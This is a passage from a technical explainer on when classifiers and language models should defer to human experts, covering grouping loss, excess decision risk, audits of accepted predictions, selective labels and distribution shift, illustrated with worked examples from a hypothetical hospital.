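| Keep magnified, reverse phone | 90 | 0 |
| Defer every prediction | 96 | 120 |
| Keep magnified, defer phone | 99 | 60 |

The record by label led the hospital to defer all "malignant" predictions. Splitting the label gives a more accurate result with half the consultations. (The dermatologist is right on 70% of the phone cases, although nobody could beat 55% from the photograph alone, so seeing the patient must have supplied extra information.)

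Whether the gap between the subgroups counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. A photograph shows how it was taken, so a better model could use the difference. If the subgroups instead differed in family history, which the photograph does not show, the whole error would be noise that only an extra input could reduce, like the blood test in the chest X-ray example. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) uses this idea in a data-collection method that adds new types of input to lower aleatoric uncertainty and more observations to lower epistemic uncertainty.

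### Calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a decomposition by Kull and Flach that makes this exact. Let s be the probability the model gives a case, c the average true rate among all cases that get the same s, q the true rate for the case itself, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. Under squared error,

E[(s − y)²] = E[(s − c)²] + E[(c − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

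The terms on the right are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. Calibration loss arises when the model's probabilities are wrong on average. Grouping loss arises when the model gives one probability to cases whose true probabilities differ. Both are epistemic, since the ideal predictor has neither, while the irreducible loss is aleatoric.

In the example, s and c are both 0.7, so the calibration loss is 0. The true rate differs from 0.7 by 0.25 in both subgroups, so the grouping loss is 0.25², or 0.0625. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.1475. If the model had output 0.9 for every lesion, the calibration loss would have been 0.04. Recalibration, which replaces 0.9 with the observed 0.7, would remove that 0.04 but leave the grouping and irreducible losses, which total 0.21, unchanged.

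How that 0.21 divides between ignorance and noise is exactly what the accuracy of 70% leaves open:

| True rates among "malignant" predictions | Accuracy | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Ideal predictor's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every lesion | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 for half, 0.45 for half | 0.70 | 0.0625 | 0.1475 | 0.25 |
| 1 for 70%, 0 for 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |

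Recording accuracy by label can itself add grouping loss. If a calibrated model gives 0.8 to half of its "malignant" predictions and 0.6 to the rest, a record that merges them at 0.7 loses a correct distinction and adds 0.01 to the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that merging scores into bins never lowers the grouping loss. This is one reason to keep the confidence score in the record, as CoDoC does.

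### Estimating grouping loss from outcomes

Nobody observes q, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues compare averages instead. They take cases with similar scores, divide them into regions by their features, and measure how much the share of positives varies between regions. This variation is part of the grouping loss. The method doesn't measure variation within a region, so the result is a lower bound on the grouping loss, and better-chosen regions bring it closer to the true value.

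Regions also differ by chance. If all 120 lesions had a true rate of 0.7 and the hospital divided them into twelve groups of ten, the observed shares would still vary, and a naive calculation would give an average grouping loss of about 0.019 even though the true loss is 0. The estimator therefore subtracts the variation expected from chance.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 ready-made image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Recalibration did not remove this loss. The classifiers had little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on and no sign of it on five that it had. So a calibrated model may be fairly trustworthy on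 individual cases when the material is familiar, but much less so elsewhere.

Bins make poor use of data, because the estimator cannot combine what it learns at different confidence levels. If the model is overconfident by 0.25 on phone photographs whether it says 0.7 or 0.9, those photographs belong together. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, therefore work without bins. Their method needs only the model's confidence scores, the inputs and one label per case. An unsigned summary of the paper on the website Papernotes gives the procedure, which for the lesions would go like this:

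1. Collect labelled cases and divide them into 10% for calibration, 40% for fitting and 50% for evaluation.
2. Calibrate the scores by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed frequencies. Here every lesion gets 0.7.
3. Subtract the calibrated probability from each outcome. The remainder, called the residual, is 0.3 for a malignant lesion and −0.7 for any other.
4. Grow a decision tree, which splits the cases by their features until those in each final group, or leaf, have similar residuals. Each leaf must hold at least 15 cases. For images and text, the tree can split on a network's internal representation of the input.
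5. Average the residuals in each leaf, using cases that played no part in choosing the splits. The averages are +0.25 for magnified photographs and −0.25 for phone photographs.
6. Square each average, subtract the part due to chance, and average over the leaves in proportion to their size.

As a formula, with p the share of cases in a leaf, r the average residual, v the variance of the residuals and n the number of cases,

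grouping loss ≈ Σ p (r² − v/n)

If the evaluation cases were the 120 lesions, r² would be 0.0625 in both leaves, the correction would average 0.0025, and the estimate would be 0.060.

The separate cases in step 5 matter because a search through enough features always turns up something. Suppose the hospital tried 100 meaningless ways of halving the 120 lesions. The most uneven of them would typically show about 49 correct in one half and 35 in the other, a gap of 23 percentage points produced by luck alone. Fresh cases would expose it. (A gap as large as 57 against 27 would be practically impossible by luck.)

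With a finite sample, the estimate tends to be too low because a leaf may still contain different kinds of cases. The estimate converges on the true grouping loss under certain conditions on how the tree grows with the data. Papernotes reports a test on more than 16 million cases of weather data, with artificial labels so that the true value (0.0041) was known. The new estimator approached that value from below and needed fewer cases than the older one.

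This approach uses outcomes, so it can detect errors that all members of an ensemble share. For example, the earlier X-ray model ignored the difference between portable and fixed machines. A tree that split the films by machine would reveal the grouping loss of 0.04.

### From grouping loss to excess decision risk

Grouping loss concerns probabilities, and a wrong probability does not always lead to a wrong decision. If the true rates in the two subgroups were 0.85 and 0.55, the model's 0.7 would be wrong for every lesion, but "malignant" would still be the better label for all of them.

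Melo and colleagues therefore also estimate the excess decision risk, which is the extra cost of the model's decision compared with the ideal predictor's. It is the conditional regret of the epistemic rule, measured against outcomes instead of the model's own hypotheses. Let a be the cost of a false alarm and b the cost of a missed cancer, with correct decisions free. Treating a lesion as malignant is then worthwhile if its true rate is at least t = a/(a + b). The estimate for a new lesion takes three more steps:

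1. Find the lesion's leaf and add the leaf's average residual to the calibrated probability. A phone photograph gets 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45.
2. Compare the decision this corrected probability implies with the decision the model made.
3. If they agree, the excess risk is 0. If they differ, it is (a + b) times the distance between the corrected probability and t.

When both errors have a weight of 1, the threshold t is 0.5. The corrected probability of 0.45 falls below it, so the decisions differ and the excess risk is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, the same amount by which reversing the answer cut the error. For a magnified photograph, the corrected probability is 0.95, so the decisions agree and the excess risk is 0. When a missed cancer has ten times the weight of a false alarm, t drops to 0.09 and the excess risk is 0 for both subgroups, because a 45% chance of cancer is then enough to treat a lesion as malignant.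 The grouping loss is 0.0625 under both weightings.

Excess risk can also come from poor calibration, which is easier to fix. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) splits the average excess risk into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping, which helps a developer tell whether recalibration would be enough or the model needs further training. In the lesion example, all the excess risk comes from grouping, so recalibration would not reduce it.

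With an estimate of this kind, the hospital can use the better answer from the leaf that flags a lesion instead of deferring. On phone photographs, this correction raises the model's accuracy from 45% to 55%, and the dermatologist's accuracy is 70%. The fair comparison is with the corrected model, so deferral gains 15 percentage points rather than 25.

### The language-model audit and cascade

Melo and colleagues used their estimators on language models that answered questions with noisy answers. According to Papernotes, they tested 27 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. One task is to predict from a person's details whether they have a high income. Two people with the same details can have different incomes, so even an ideal predictor makes mistakes.

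Melo and colleagues found substantial grouping loss, though less in larger models and in those with instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The leaves of the tree also give a readable list of the people for whom a model's estimates are wrong. In an example from Papernotes, the models underestimated the chance that experienced women with graduate degrees had a high income, even after calibration.

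They then built a cascade from four Llama models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest model answers first. If the estimated excess decision risk of its answer is above a threshold, the question goes to the next model, and so on. Varoquaux (2025), in *Uncertainty in the LLM era*, illustrates the reasoning with two questions. A language model cannot determine which shirt he is wearing today, so a larger one would not help. It should be able to give Einstein's date of birth, so if its answer is uncertain, a larger model is worth the extra compute.

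Papernotes reports that, on the income task, the cascade was 4% more accurate than the largest model used alone, at about 30% of its cost. It was also up to 2% more accurate than both a cascade that used only calibration and a router trained to predict which model would do well. Passing questions on whenever a model's own confidence was low did not work, because the models were poorly calibrated.

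*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) explains that when a cascade's final answer always comes unchanged from one of its models, the cascade can beat its largest model only if the cheaper model keeps some cases that it gets right and the stronger one would have got wrong. Such cases were rare in the paper's tests of cheap models that judge work against a rubric. One model's best cascades had at most 14 of them in each set of cases with graded scores. The gain on the income task therefore depends on the Llama models making different mistakes, and models that fail on the same questions would not reproduce it.

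The labelled survey answers may also explain part of the gain. The tree learns from them where each small model goes wrong, and the largest model lacks that information when it answers alone. A good baseline would be a small model corrected by its own tree, without deferral. The excess risk is also limited, like every epistemic signal, because it compares the model with an ideal predictor rather than with whatever takes over. The 70-billion-parameter model may share the small model's weaknesses.

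### Predicting the error directly

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) estimates the same quantity more directly. Its method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model to predict the first model's loss on each input, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. The result estimates how much the first model's expected loss exceeds the ideal predictor's.

| Photographs | Expected squared error | Noise | Remainder |
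|---|---|---|---|
| Magnified | 0.11 | 0.0475 | 0.0625 |
| Phone | 0.31 | 0.2475 | 0.0625 |

An error predictor on its own would predict almost three times as much error for the phone photographs as for the magnified ones. After the subtraction, the two values are equal, because 0.7 is equally far from the truth for both kinds of photograph.

The method's main attraction is that its estimate of uncertainty includes bias. Lahlou and colleagues show this with a Gaussian process, which fits a curve to data and draws a band of uncertainty around it. They gave it points at both ends of an interval, and in the gap between them the band failed badly to enclose the true curve. An error predictor trained to relate the process's predicted variance to its actual errors gave more reasonable estimates of uncertainty there.

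For a numerical prediction, such as the thickness of a lesion in millimetres, the expected squared error is σ² + (f − μ)², where σ² is the variance of the noise, f the prediction and μ the true average. An expected squared error of 4 could mean a prediction equal to μ with a noise variance of 4, or a prediction that is 2 millimetres off with no noise. The sensible responses to these two cases are opposite, so we need to subtract the noise variance to tell them apart.

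Repeated labels separate the two. Half the average squared difference between two independent measurements of the same lesion estimates σ², regardless of the model's prediction. For yes-or-no labels, this equals half the share of pairs that disagree. On the phone photographs, 49.5% of independent pairs would disagree, which gives the 0.2475 in the table. As with the X-rays, though, the paired labels would have to be readers' opinions.

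Without repeats, estimating epistemic uncertainty requires an assumption about the noise. The most cautious choice is to subtract no noise from the predicted error. Lahlou and colleagues note that the predicted error is then an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty, which complements the lower bound from a partition. But a deferral rule based on this upper bound uses total uncertainty, so it cannot distinguish noise from ignorance.

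With yes-or-no labels, another option is to assume that cases the error predictor treats alike have the same true rate, q. When the model predicts 0.7, its expected squared error is 0.49 − 0.4q, so a predicted error of 0.31 implies that q is 0.45, the noise is 0.2475 and the epistemic part is 0.0625. But suppose half the phone photographs have a true rate of 0.9 and half a rate of 0, and the error predictor does not distinguish them. The average error is still 0.31, but the noise is only 0.045 and the epistemic part is 0.265, more than four times the estimate. The tree method of Melo and colleagues relies on the same assumption within each leaf.

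Error predictors also need errors to learn from, and a good model makes few. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) describes a deferral system for environmental predictions that estimates the chance of an error from signals such as the model's confidence, the disagreement in an ensemble and the distance from the training data. The 488 days set aside for calibration contained too few errors to fit the system reliably, so the developers added 707 predictions from earlier periods, each made by models trained only on prior dates. The combined 1,195 cases included about 98 errors, a rate of 8.2%. The system does not subtract noise, so it estimates the total chance of a mistake.

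### Why the probability for one case stays out of reach

The need for an assumption extends beyond these particular methods. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for the probability of a label given a case's features, requiring them to be valid whatever the distribution of the data. She found that when no exact input has a positive chance of recurring, as with photographs, the width of such intervals has a lower bound that does not depend on the sample size.

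Suppose every photograph has a 0.7 chance of showing a malignant lesion. Now suppose instead that each photograph's label is already settled, with a random 70% certain to be malignant and the rest certain not to be. The data would look the same in both cases, because the hospital never sees the same photograph twice and so gets only one label for each.

A method that assumes nothing has to work in both worlds. In the world with settled labels, the true probability is always 1 or 0, and nothing in the data shows which it is for a new photograph. Suppose the hospital wants its intervals to contain the true probability for 90% of new photographs. If every interval includes 1, that covers only the 70% of photographs whose true probability is 1. To reach 90%, two thirds of the intervals must also include 0. An interval that includes both 0 and 1 is useless, and another million photographs would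 not reduce the share of intervals that must include both.

This does not contradict the convergence result for the tree. Convergence means that for any given distribution the estimate will eventually be close to the truth, but the result does not specify how many cases that takes. For some distributions, it could take far more than any hospital will ever have. The hospital can instead assume a form for the probabilities, such as a simple formula with a few unknown numbers, and Barber notes that ordinary inference is then possible within that formula. Or it can estimate averages over groups instead of probabilities for single cases.

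### What finer groups gain and what they cost

Splitting a label leaves fewer cases in each group, but a large difference between the groups can make up for this. When the hospital split "malignant" by type of photograph, the 95% range was 0.86 to 0.98 for magnified photographs and 0.33 to 0.58 for phone photographs. The range for phone photographs is wider than the label's original range, but it lies entirely below 0.80, and the range for magnified photographs lies entirely above it. If a dermatologist is right on 80% of either kind, the hospital should clearly defer on phone photographs and not on magnified ones.

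Splitting the cases further soon leaves too few in each group to estimate its accuracy usefully. With twelve groups of ten lesions, even a group with nine correct predictions has a range of 0.59 to 0.98. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups. To estimate the accuracy in all of them at once to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, the hospital would need 2,125 cases per group by Hoeffding's inequality, or about 2.2 million in total. It would need even more if some combinations of features were rare.

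One way to need fewer cases is to let the groups overlap, so that each case counts towards several averages. Multicalibration, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe as a guarantee between the overall average and the individual, requires a model to be calibrated within every subgroup that an efficient procedure can identify. It would catch the problem with the phone photographs if type of photograph were among the features considered. It does not cover subgroups that nobody can describe in terms of the inputs.

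Another option is to use a narrow group where the evidence is good enough and a broader one elsewhere. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) arranges groups in a tree and sends each case to the narrowest group that has passed a test of its error rate. The broader group then receives only the cases left over from the narrower ones, so its accuracy has to be measured on those cases. If the hospital approves the magnified photographs as a separate group, the remaining "malignant" predictions are all for phone photographs. Their accuracy is 45%, and the label's overall 70% no longer applies to either group. The hospital can use separate test cases for each level of the tree, which keeps the guarantee valid but leaves fewer cases at every level. Reusing the same cases throughout gives it more data for each group, but the proof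 of the guarantee then fails, because which cases are left over depends on the same outcomes used to measure the error rate.

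## Keeping the record valid when outcomes are missing or cases change

Once a hospital starts to defer, its deferral rule often determines which outcomes anyone checks, so the accuracy record may cover an unrepresentative part of the caseload. Patients, diseases and software can also change after the hospital builds the record.

### Outcomes known only for deferred cases

Suppose a hospital's new classifier labels 1,000 lesions "benign". The classifier is least confident about 200 of them, so the hospital defers those to a dermatologist, who biopsies each one. The biopsies show that 120 are benign, so the classifier was right on 60%. The other 800 patients go home without biopsies, so the hospital does not know that 760 of their lesions (95%) are benign. The classifier's true accuracy on the "benign" label is (120 + 760)/1,000, or 88%, but the accuracy on record is 60% because only the deferred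 cases were recorded.

If the dermatologist is right on 80% of such lesions, a hospital that trusted the recorded 60% accuracy would defer every "benign" prediction. That would waste the dermatologist's time, but the hospital would soon discover the mistake from the extra biopsies. A decline in the model's accuracy on accepted cases is more dangerous, because the record would contain none of the new errors. If that accuracy fell from 95% to 70%, wrongly accepted lesions would rise from 40 to 240, and the recorded accuracy would still be 60%.

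Checking more cases does not help when the checked cases favour the worse of two predictors. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect. Suppose the model is 5 percentage points more accurate than the dermatologist overall, but looks 5 points less accurate on the cases that the hospital checks. If the difference between them on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.5, the hospital will choose wrongly 69% of the time after 25 checks and 98% after 400.

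Online platforms have the same problem. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes systems in which people review only the posts an algorithm sends them. Reviews also arrive late when the queue is long, so the most recent part of the record may be the least complete.

### A random audit

The hospital can correct the record by checking some accepted cases at random. Suppose it draws 40 of the 800 accepted lesions and follows them up, and 38 turn out to be benign. Each accepted lesion had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each one in the audit represents 20. The general formula is

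estimated accuracy = Σ(cᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

The sums run over the checked cases, cᵢ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and πᵢ is the probability that the hospital would check case i, which is 1 for deferred cases. The estimate is (120 + 38 × 20)/(200 + 40 × 20) = 880/1,000, or 88%. Without the weights it would be 158/240, or 66%.

The 88% describes the label as a whole. The hospital needs the 95% to decide whether to keep accepting the 800, so it should also record the accepted and deferred cases separately.

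An audit of 40 cases is small, so its estimate is imprecise. With a flat prior, 38 correct out of 40 gives a 95% range of 0.83 to 0.98 for the accepted cases, and therefore about 0.79 to 0.91 for the whole label. One more error in the audit would have lowered the estimate by 2 percentage points. Such an audit also has a 12% chance of finding none of the 40 errors, which would make the estimate 92%.

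Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for the standard error of such an estimate. For one audited group with a share w of all cases, it is

w × √[(1 − n/N) × s²/n]

where n is the number checked out of N and s² is the variance of the outcomes. Here it comes to 2.7 points. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, whatever the true accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality would require checks on 473 of the 800 lesions.

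Choi and colleagues also calculate the range of overall accuracy that the known outcomes allow, without assuming anything about how the hospital chose which lesions to check. With 240 lesions checked, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 16% to 92%, because the other 760 predictions could all be wrong or all be right. A narrower range is justified only because of the random draw, and would not be if a doctor had picked forty lesions because they looked easy.

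Grouping cases by confidence can make an audit more efficient even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the confidence is used only to form the groups. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group received checks in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when every group received the same number.

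A hospital can also guess how likely each accepted prediction is to be right, then use the audit to correct the guesses. If it gives each of the 800 accepted predictions a 90% chance of being right, the expected total is 720. In the audit, 38 predictions were right, each 0.1 above the guess, and two were wrong, each 0.9 below it. These differences sum to 2. Multiplying by the weight of 20 gives a correction of 40, so the corrected total is 760. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that such an estimate is unbiased even if the model behind the guesses is wrong, provided the evaluator draws the audits at random with known probabilities. Good guesses that vary from case to case make the estimate more precise.

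Pinterest uses such weights. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that screens content there. People review the items it escalates, but mostly check only a sample of those it passes. The company logs each item's audit probability and limits extreme weights, which keeps one rare audit from dominating the estimate but adds some bias.

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of retraining on the labels a company already has. They retrained the model on different selections of past cases and measured the share of low-quality items it missed when it passed half of all items. The share was 16% after training on a random sample and 72% after training on the model's own observed errors.

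### When nobody can draw a random sample

An audit cannot obtain some outcomes. For example, a court cannot release defendants at random to see who returns for trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), though medical researchers had studied a version of it, verification bias, since at least the early 1980s.

Their solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80. Contraction takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the ten that the model ranks as riskiest, and compares how many of the remaining 80 fail to return with how many of the stricter judge's 80 do. The comparison is fair if both judges receive similar cases. A hospital could do the same with dermatologists who differ in how readily they order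 biopsies.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the problem from a lending company. When an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment data showed who was right. When an officer refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no outcome to check. If these refused applicants make up 10% of the total and both kinds of error count equally, the difference in error rate between the model and the officers is uncertain by 20 percentage points, because anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. D'Amour explains how recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues narrows this range with a randomised trial of two human-run systems, since outcomes missing under one system can be observed under the other.

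Missing outcomes can reverse what a model learns. Suppose 10% of patients with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG) have a heart problem that the ECG cannot show. Doctors, who also see the patients' symptoms, order an invasive test for 90% of those patients and for 10% of the others. Half of the tested patients with a normal ECG have the problem, compared with 1.2% of the untested ones. A model that learns only from tested patients will treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger.

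Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a pattern of this kind in real ECGs. They measured how often a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Three models trained on tested patients scored 0.74 to 0.77 on such patients but only 0.38 to 0.48 on untested ones. The untested patients had no test results, so the second set of scores uses a different outcome, later heart events. Even so, scores below 0.5 mean that, more often than not, the models ranked a patient who had a later heart event below one who didn't. Models trained on types of heart attack that show on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 on the untested patients.

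Statistical adjustment cannot reliably correct for missing outcomes. It cannot account for symptoms that the doctor saw but nobody recorded, and De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even without such hidden factors. For example, if a certain kind of case is never checked, reweighting the other cases cannot make them represent it. In simulations in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), selective labels lowered the performance of every method that learned from outcomes, and the drop was especially large for the learned deferral method that followed Madras and colleagues.

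### The same model with a different mix of cases

Even a complete record can mislead if the hospital starts using the model on different patients. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the record and the cases the model is now used on. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the hospital moves it from a specialist clinic, where 10% of patients have the disease, to general screening, where 2% do.

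| Prevalence | True positives per 1,000 | False positives per 1,000 | Positive predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The model has not changed, but its positive predictions are now correct far less often than in its record. Its negative predictions are now correct 99.8% of the time, up from 98.8%.

The hospital can detect this shift before it has any outcomes, because the share of positive predictions drops from 13.5% to 6.7%. Let r be that share, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The prevalence is then (r − f)/(s − f), which gives 10% before the shift and 2% after it. The hospital can use the new prevalence to recalculate the accuracy of each predicted label. The accuracy for each true label carries over to the new population, so it is more useful here than it was in the original record.

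This correction assumes that sick patients in general screening look like sick patients in the clinic. If the screening patients are at an earlier stage of disease, the sensitivity will probably be lower and the formula will give the wrong prevalence, so the hospital will need new outcomes.

### New classes, updates and old evidence

A classifier with three labels must give one of them to a lesion of a fourth type. Suppose the model has labelled 1,000 lesions "benign", 950 of them correctly, and then also labels 20 lesions of a new and dangerous type "benign". Its accuracy for that label falls only from 95% to 93%. The model is wrong on every lesion of the new type, but an audit of 40 cases would probably not show this.

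A model update makes the old record out of date, but the hospital can build a new one by running the updated model on stored cases, provided the supplier did not train on them. The audit weights remain valid because they depend on how the hospital chose which cases to check, not on the model.

Updates also need testing because they can do harm. Zhang and colleagues studied models that adjust themselves to each batch of incoming images. One adjustment worked well when the batches mixed the classes, but when images of the same class arrived together, it cut accuracy from the unchanged model's 51% to 23%. A controller that used a few labels to choose between the versions also reached 51%.

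If accuracy changes gradually, the hospital has to decide how far back its record should go. Suppose accuracy has been falling by one percentage point per 100 checked cases and is now 90%.

| Cases in the record | Average is too high by | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 50 | 0.25 points | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
| Latest 260 | 1.3 points | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |
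| Latest 800 | 4.0 points | 0.8 points | 4.1 points |

If accuracy p changes by d per case, the best length is about the cube root of 2p(1−p)/d², which is 262 here. With drift ten times slower, it would be only about 1,200. The hospital rarely knows d, but it can compare recent audits with older ones. It can also reduce the weight of old outcomes by 5% with each new batch, so that the whole record never counts for more than 20 full-weight batches.

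When a sudden change has a known date, as an update does, excluding outcomes from before that date is better than giving them less weight. Zhang and colleagues reuse earlier labels only while the relationships behind them appear stable, which they check periodically with new labels.

Retraining involves a similar choice. In the Pinterest study, the model without retraining missed an average of 21.7% of low-quality items when it passed half of all items. Monthly retraining on a random sample of past cases lowered this to 17.7%, and a controlled mixture of random, uncertain and recent cases lowered it to 13.3%. These figures come from stored data on a single type of content.

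### Flagging a case unlike any in the record

Audits reveal a problem only after some cases have gone wrong. Other signals use only the input, so they can flag a strange case as it arrives. The simplest is the distance between the new case and the nearest training cases. This is usually measured in a network's internal representation rather than between raw pixels, because two photographs can differ in most of their pixels and still show the same thing.

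In the thesis *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) multiplies a classifier's raw scores by a density estimate between 0 and 1 before converting them to probabilities. The estimate measures how common similar cases were in the training data. Suppose the raw scores for two labels are 2 and −2. The leading label gets a probability of 0.98 at a density of 1, 0.60 at a density of 0.1, and 0.50 at a density of 0. Pearson also adjusts the estimate of an expert's accuracy, which moves towards the expert's average on past cases as density falls, so the system relies on that overall record when it has no evidence about similar cases.

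Conformal prediction can use density too. For each label, the hospital sets a density cut-off that 95% of the calibration cases with that label exceed. A new case receives every label whose cut-off it passes. Receiving two labels suggests that the case is familiar but ambiguous, while receiving none suggests that it is unlike either group. For numerical predictions, the hospital can widen the interval where similar cases are scarce. An estimate of a lesion's thickness might then have a margin of error of 0.6 millimetres for a common type and 3 millimetres for a rare one. The usual guarantee still requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, so a wider interval is a warning but may still be too narrow.

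### Switching policy in fraud detection

Pearson argues that a system should learn whom to trust on familiar cases and hand over unfamiliar ones. The thesis tests this on a synthetic version of a bank's fraud data. The data covers a million account applications over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged about 29,000 applications, 12% of them fraudulent, and the deferral systems assigned each flagged application to a classifier or a simulated expert.

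The systems were trained on earlier months and tested on alerts from the eighth month, after Pearson had added random noise to 20% of the cases. A missed fraud had a cost of 1 and a false alarm a cost of 0.056. The table gives the cost per 100 cases with five experts handling 40% of the alerts.

| Strategy | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned deferral, with empty sets going to experts | 5.18 | 5.25 | 4.83 |
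| Learned deferral with density-adjusted scores | 5.17 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Ordinary learned deferral | 5.55 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Deferral of empty sets only | 5.39 | 5.71 | 5.75 |
| Random deferral | 5.70 | 6.04 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, the switching system's average cost was 18% lower than that of ordinary learned deferral. Its cost was also lower under high noise than under low noise, probably because heavily altered cases are easier to detect. When Pearson altered only the numerical features, the switching system and ordinary learned deferral had nearly equal costs, at 5.06 and 5.07. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) later published the work in a journal and called the principle "uncertainty-driven policy switching".

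The result depends on simulated experts who handle altered cases better than the classifier does. Random noise also moves a case away from the training data, which is what a density estimate detects. A fraudster who copies the details of honest customers would instead move a case closer to that data.

### Uncertainty estimates against learned deferral

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They tested two learned-deferral methods and five measures of uncertainty: a classifier's ordinary probability, an ensemble, dropout, SWAG and a Bayesian network. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more. Wundram and Baumgartner measured this accuracy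 as the average of the accuracies on images with and without glaucoma.

On ordinary test images, the learned methods improved at first but got worse once they deferred more than about 15% or 40% of the images. One had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model classified them well. Accuracy rose steadily as more images were deferred using the ordinary probability, SWAG or the Bayesian network, but fell with dropout. Since the ordinary probability worked and dropout did not, the distinction between epistemic and total uncertainty does not fully explain which methods worked.

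Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the images or added noise. Blur made little difference to most methods. Under noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended, and the Bayesian network's estimates were so small that a usable threshold would have depended on the fourth or fifth decimal place. One learned method consistently deferred images that the model would have classified correctly.

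This is evidence against those two learned methods under shift, but the test of learned deferral is narrow. The measure covers only the images that the model keeps, so a method scores no higher for learning which cases a particular doctor handles well. The test set also contained only about 300 images with glaucoma, and few of them remained at high deferral rates.

None of the models acceptably classified real images from a camera that was absent from the training data, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not compare deferral on those images. A hospital in that position should stop using its model on such images until the model has been retrained or replaced.

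### Familiar cases under a new rule

Distance and density depend only on the inputs, so they cannot detect a change in how the inputs should be labeled. Suppose pathologists adopt a new definition of malignancy, and a tenth of the lesions that the model accepts as benign now count as malignant. The photographs look the same as before, so their distance from the training data, their density and their conformal sets do not change, but the model's accuracy on accepted cases falls from 95% to about 85%.

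These signals also miss errors where data is plentiful. The model that gave 0.7 to every lesion had been trained on many phone photographs and was still wrong about all of them. The signals produce false alarms too, for example when a new camera adds a harmless border to each image and makes every case look unfamiliar.

The hospital can detect a change in the rule only from outcomes, so it has to keep auditing cases that look routine. Suppose it checks 40 accepted cases a month and investigates whenever it finds five or more errors. At 95% accuracy, it would investigate needlessly in about one month in 20. If accuracy fell to 85%, it would have about a 74% chance of noticing in the first month and about a 93% chance by the end of the second.

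## Deferral by language models

Most of the earlier methods are hard to apply to a language model because it answers in free text. Suppose a hospital gives its staff a language model that answers written questions about medicines and can pass any question to a pharmacist or a larger model. The answers do not come from a fixed list of labels, so the hospital cannot keep a count for each label, and someone has to judge whether each answer is correct. Suppliers also rarely disclose their training data, so the hospital usually cannot measure how far a question lies from that data or be sure that its test questions are new to the model.

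The hospital often sees only the answer, without the probabilities behind it, but even full access would not solve the problem. As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a deployed language model is a single trained network. If we treat it as the only hypothesis, the mutual information is zero, and all of its uncertainty counts as noise, even when missing knowledge causes it. They also cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a calibrated language model must invent some facts of the kind that appear only once in its training text.

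### Keeping the record by question type

The hospital can still group past questions by type and count the correct answers, but one question can belong to several types. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug for a child with kidney disease, and the pharmacist is right on 80% of questions of any type.

| Type of question | Model's correct answers | 95% range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
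| Doses | 180 of 200 | 0.85 to 0.93 | keep |
| Children | 40 of 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 | gather more data |
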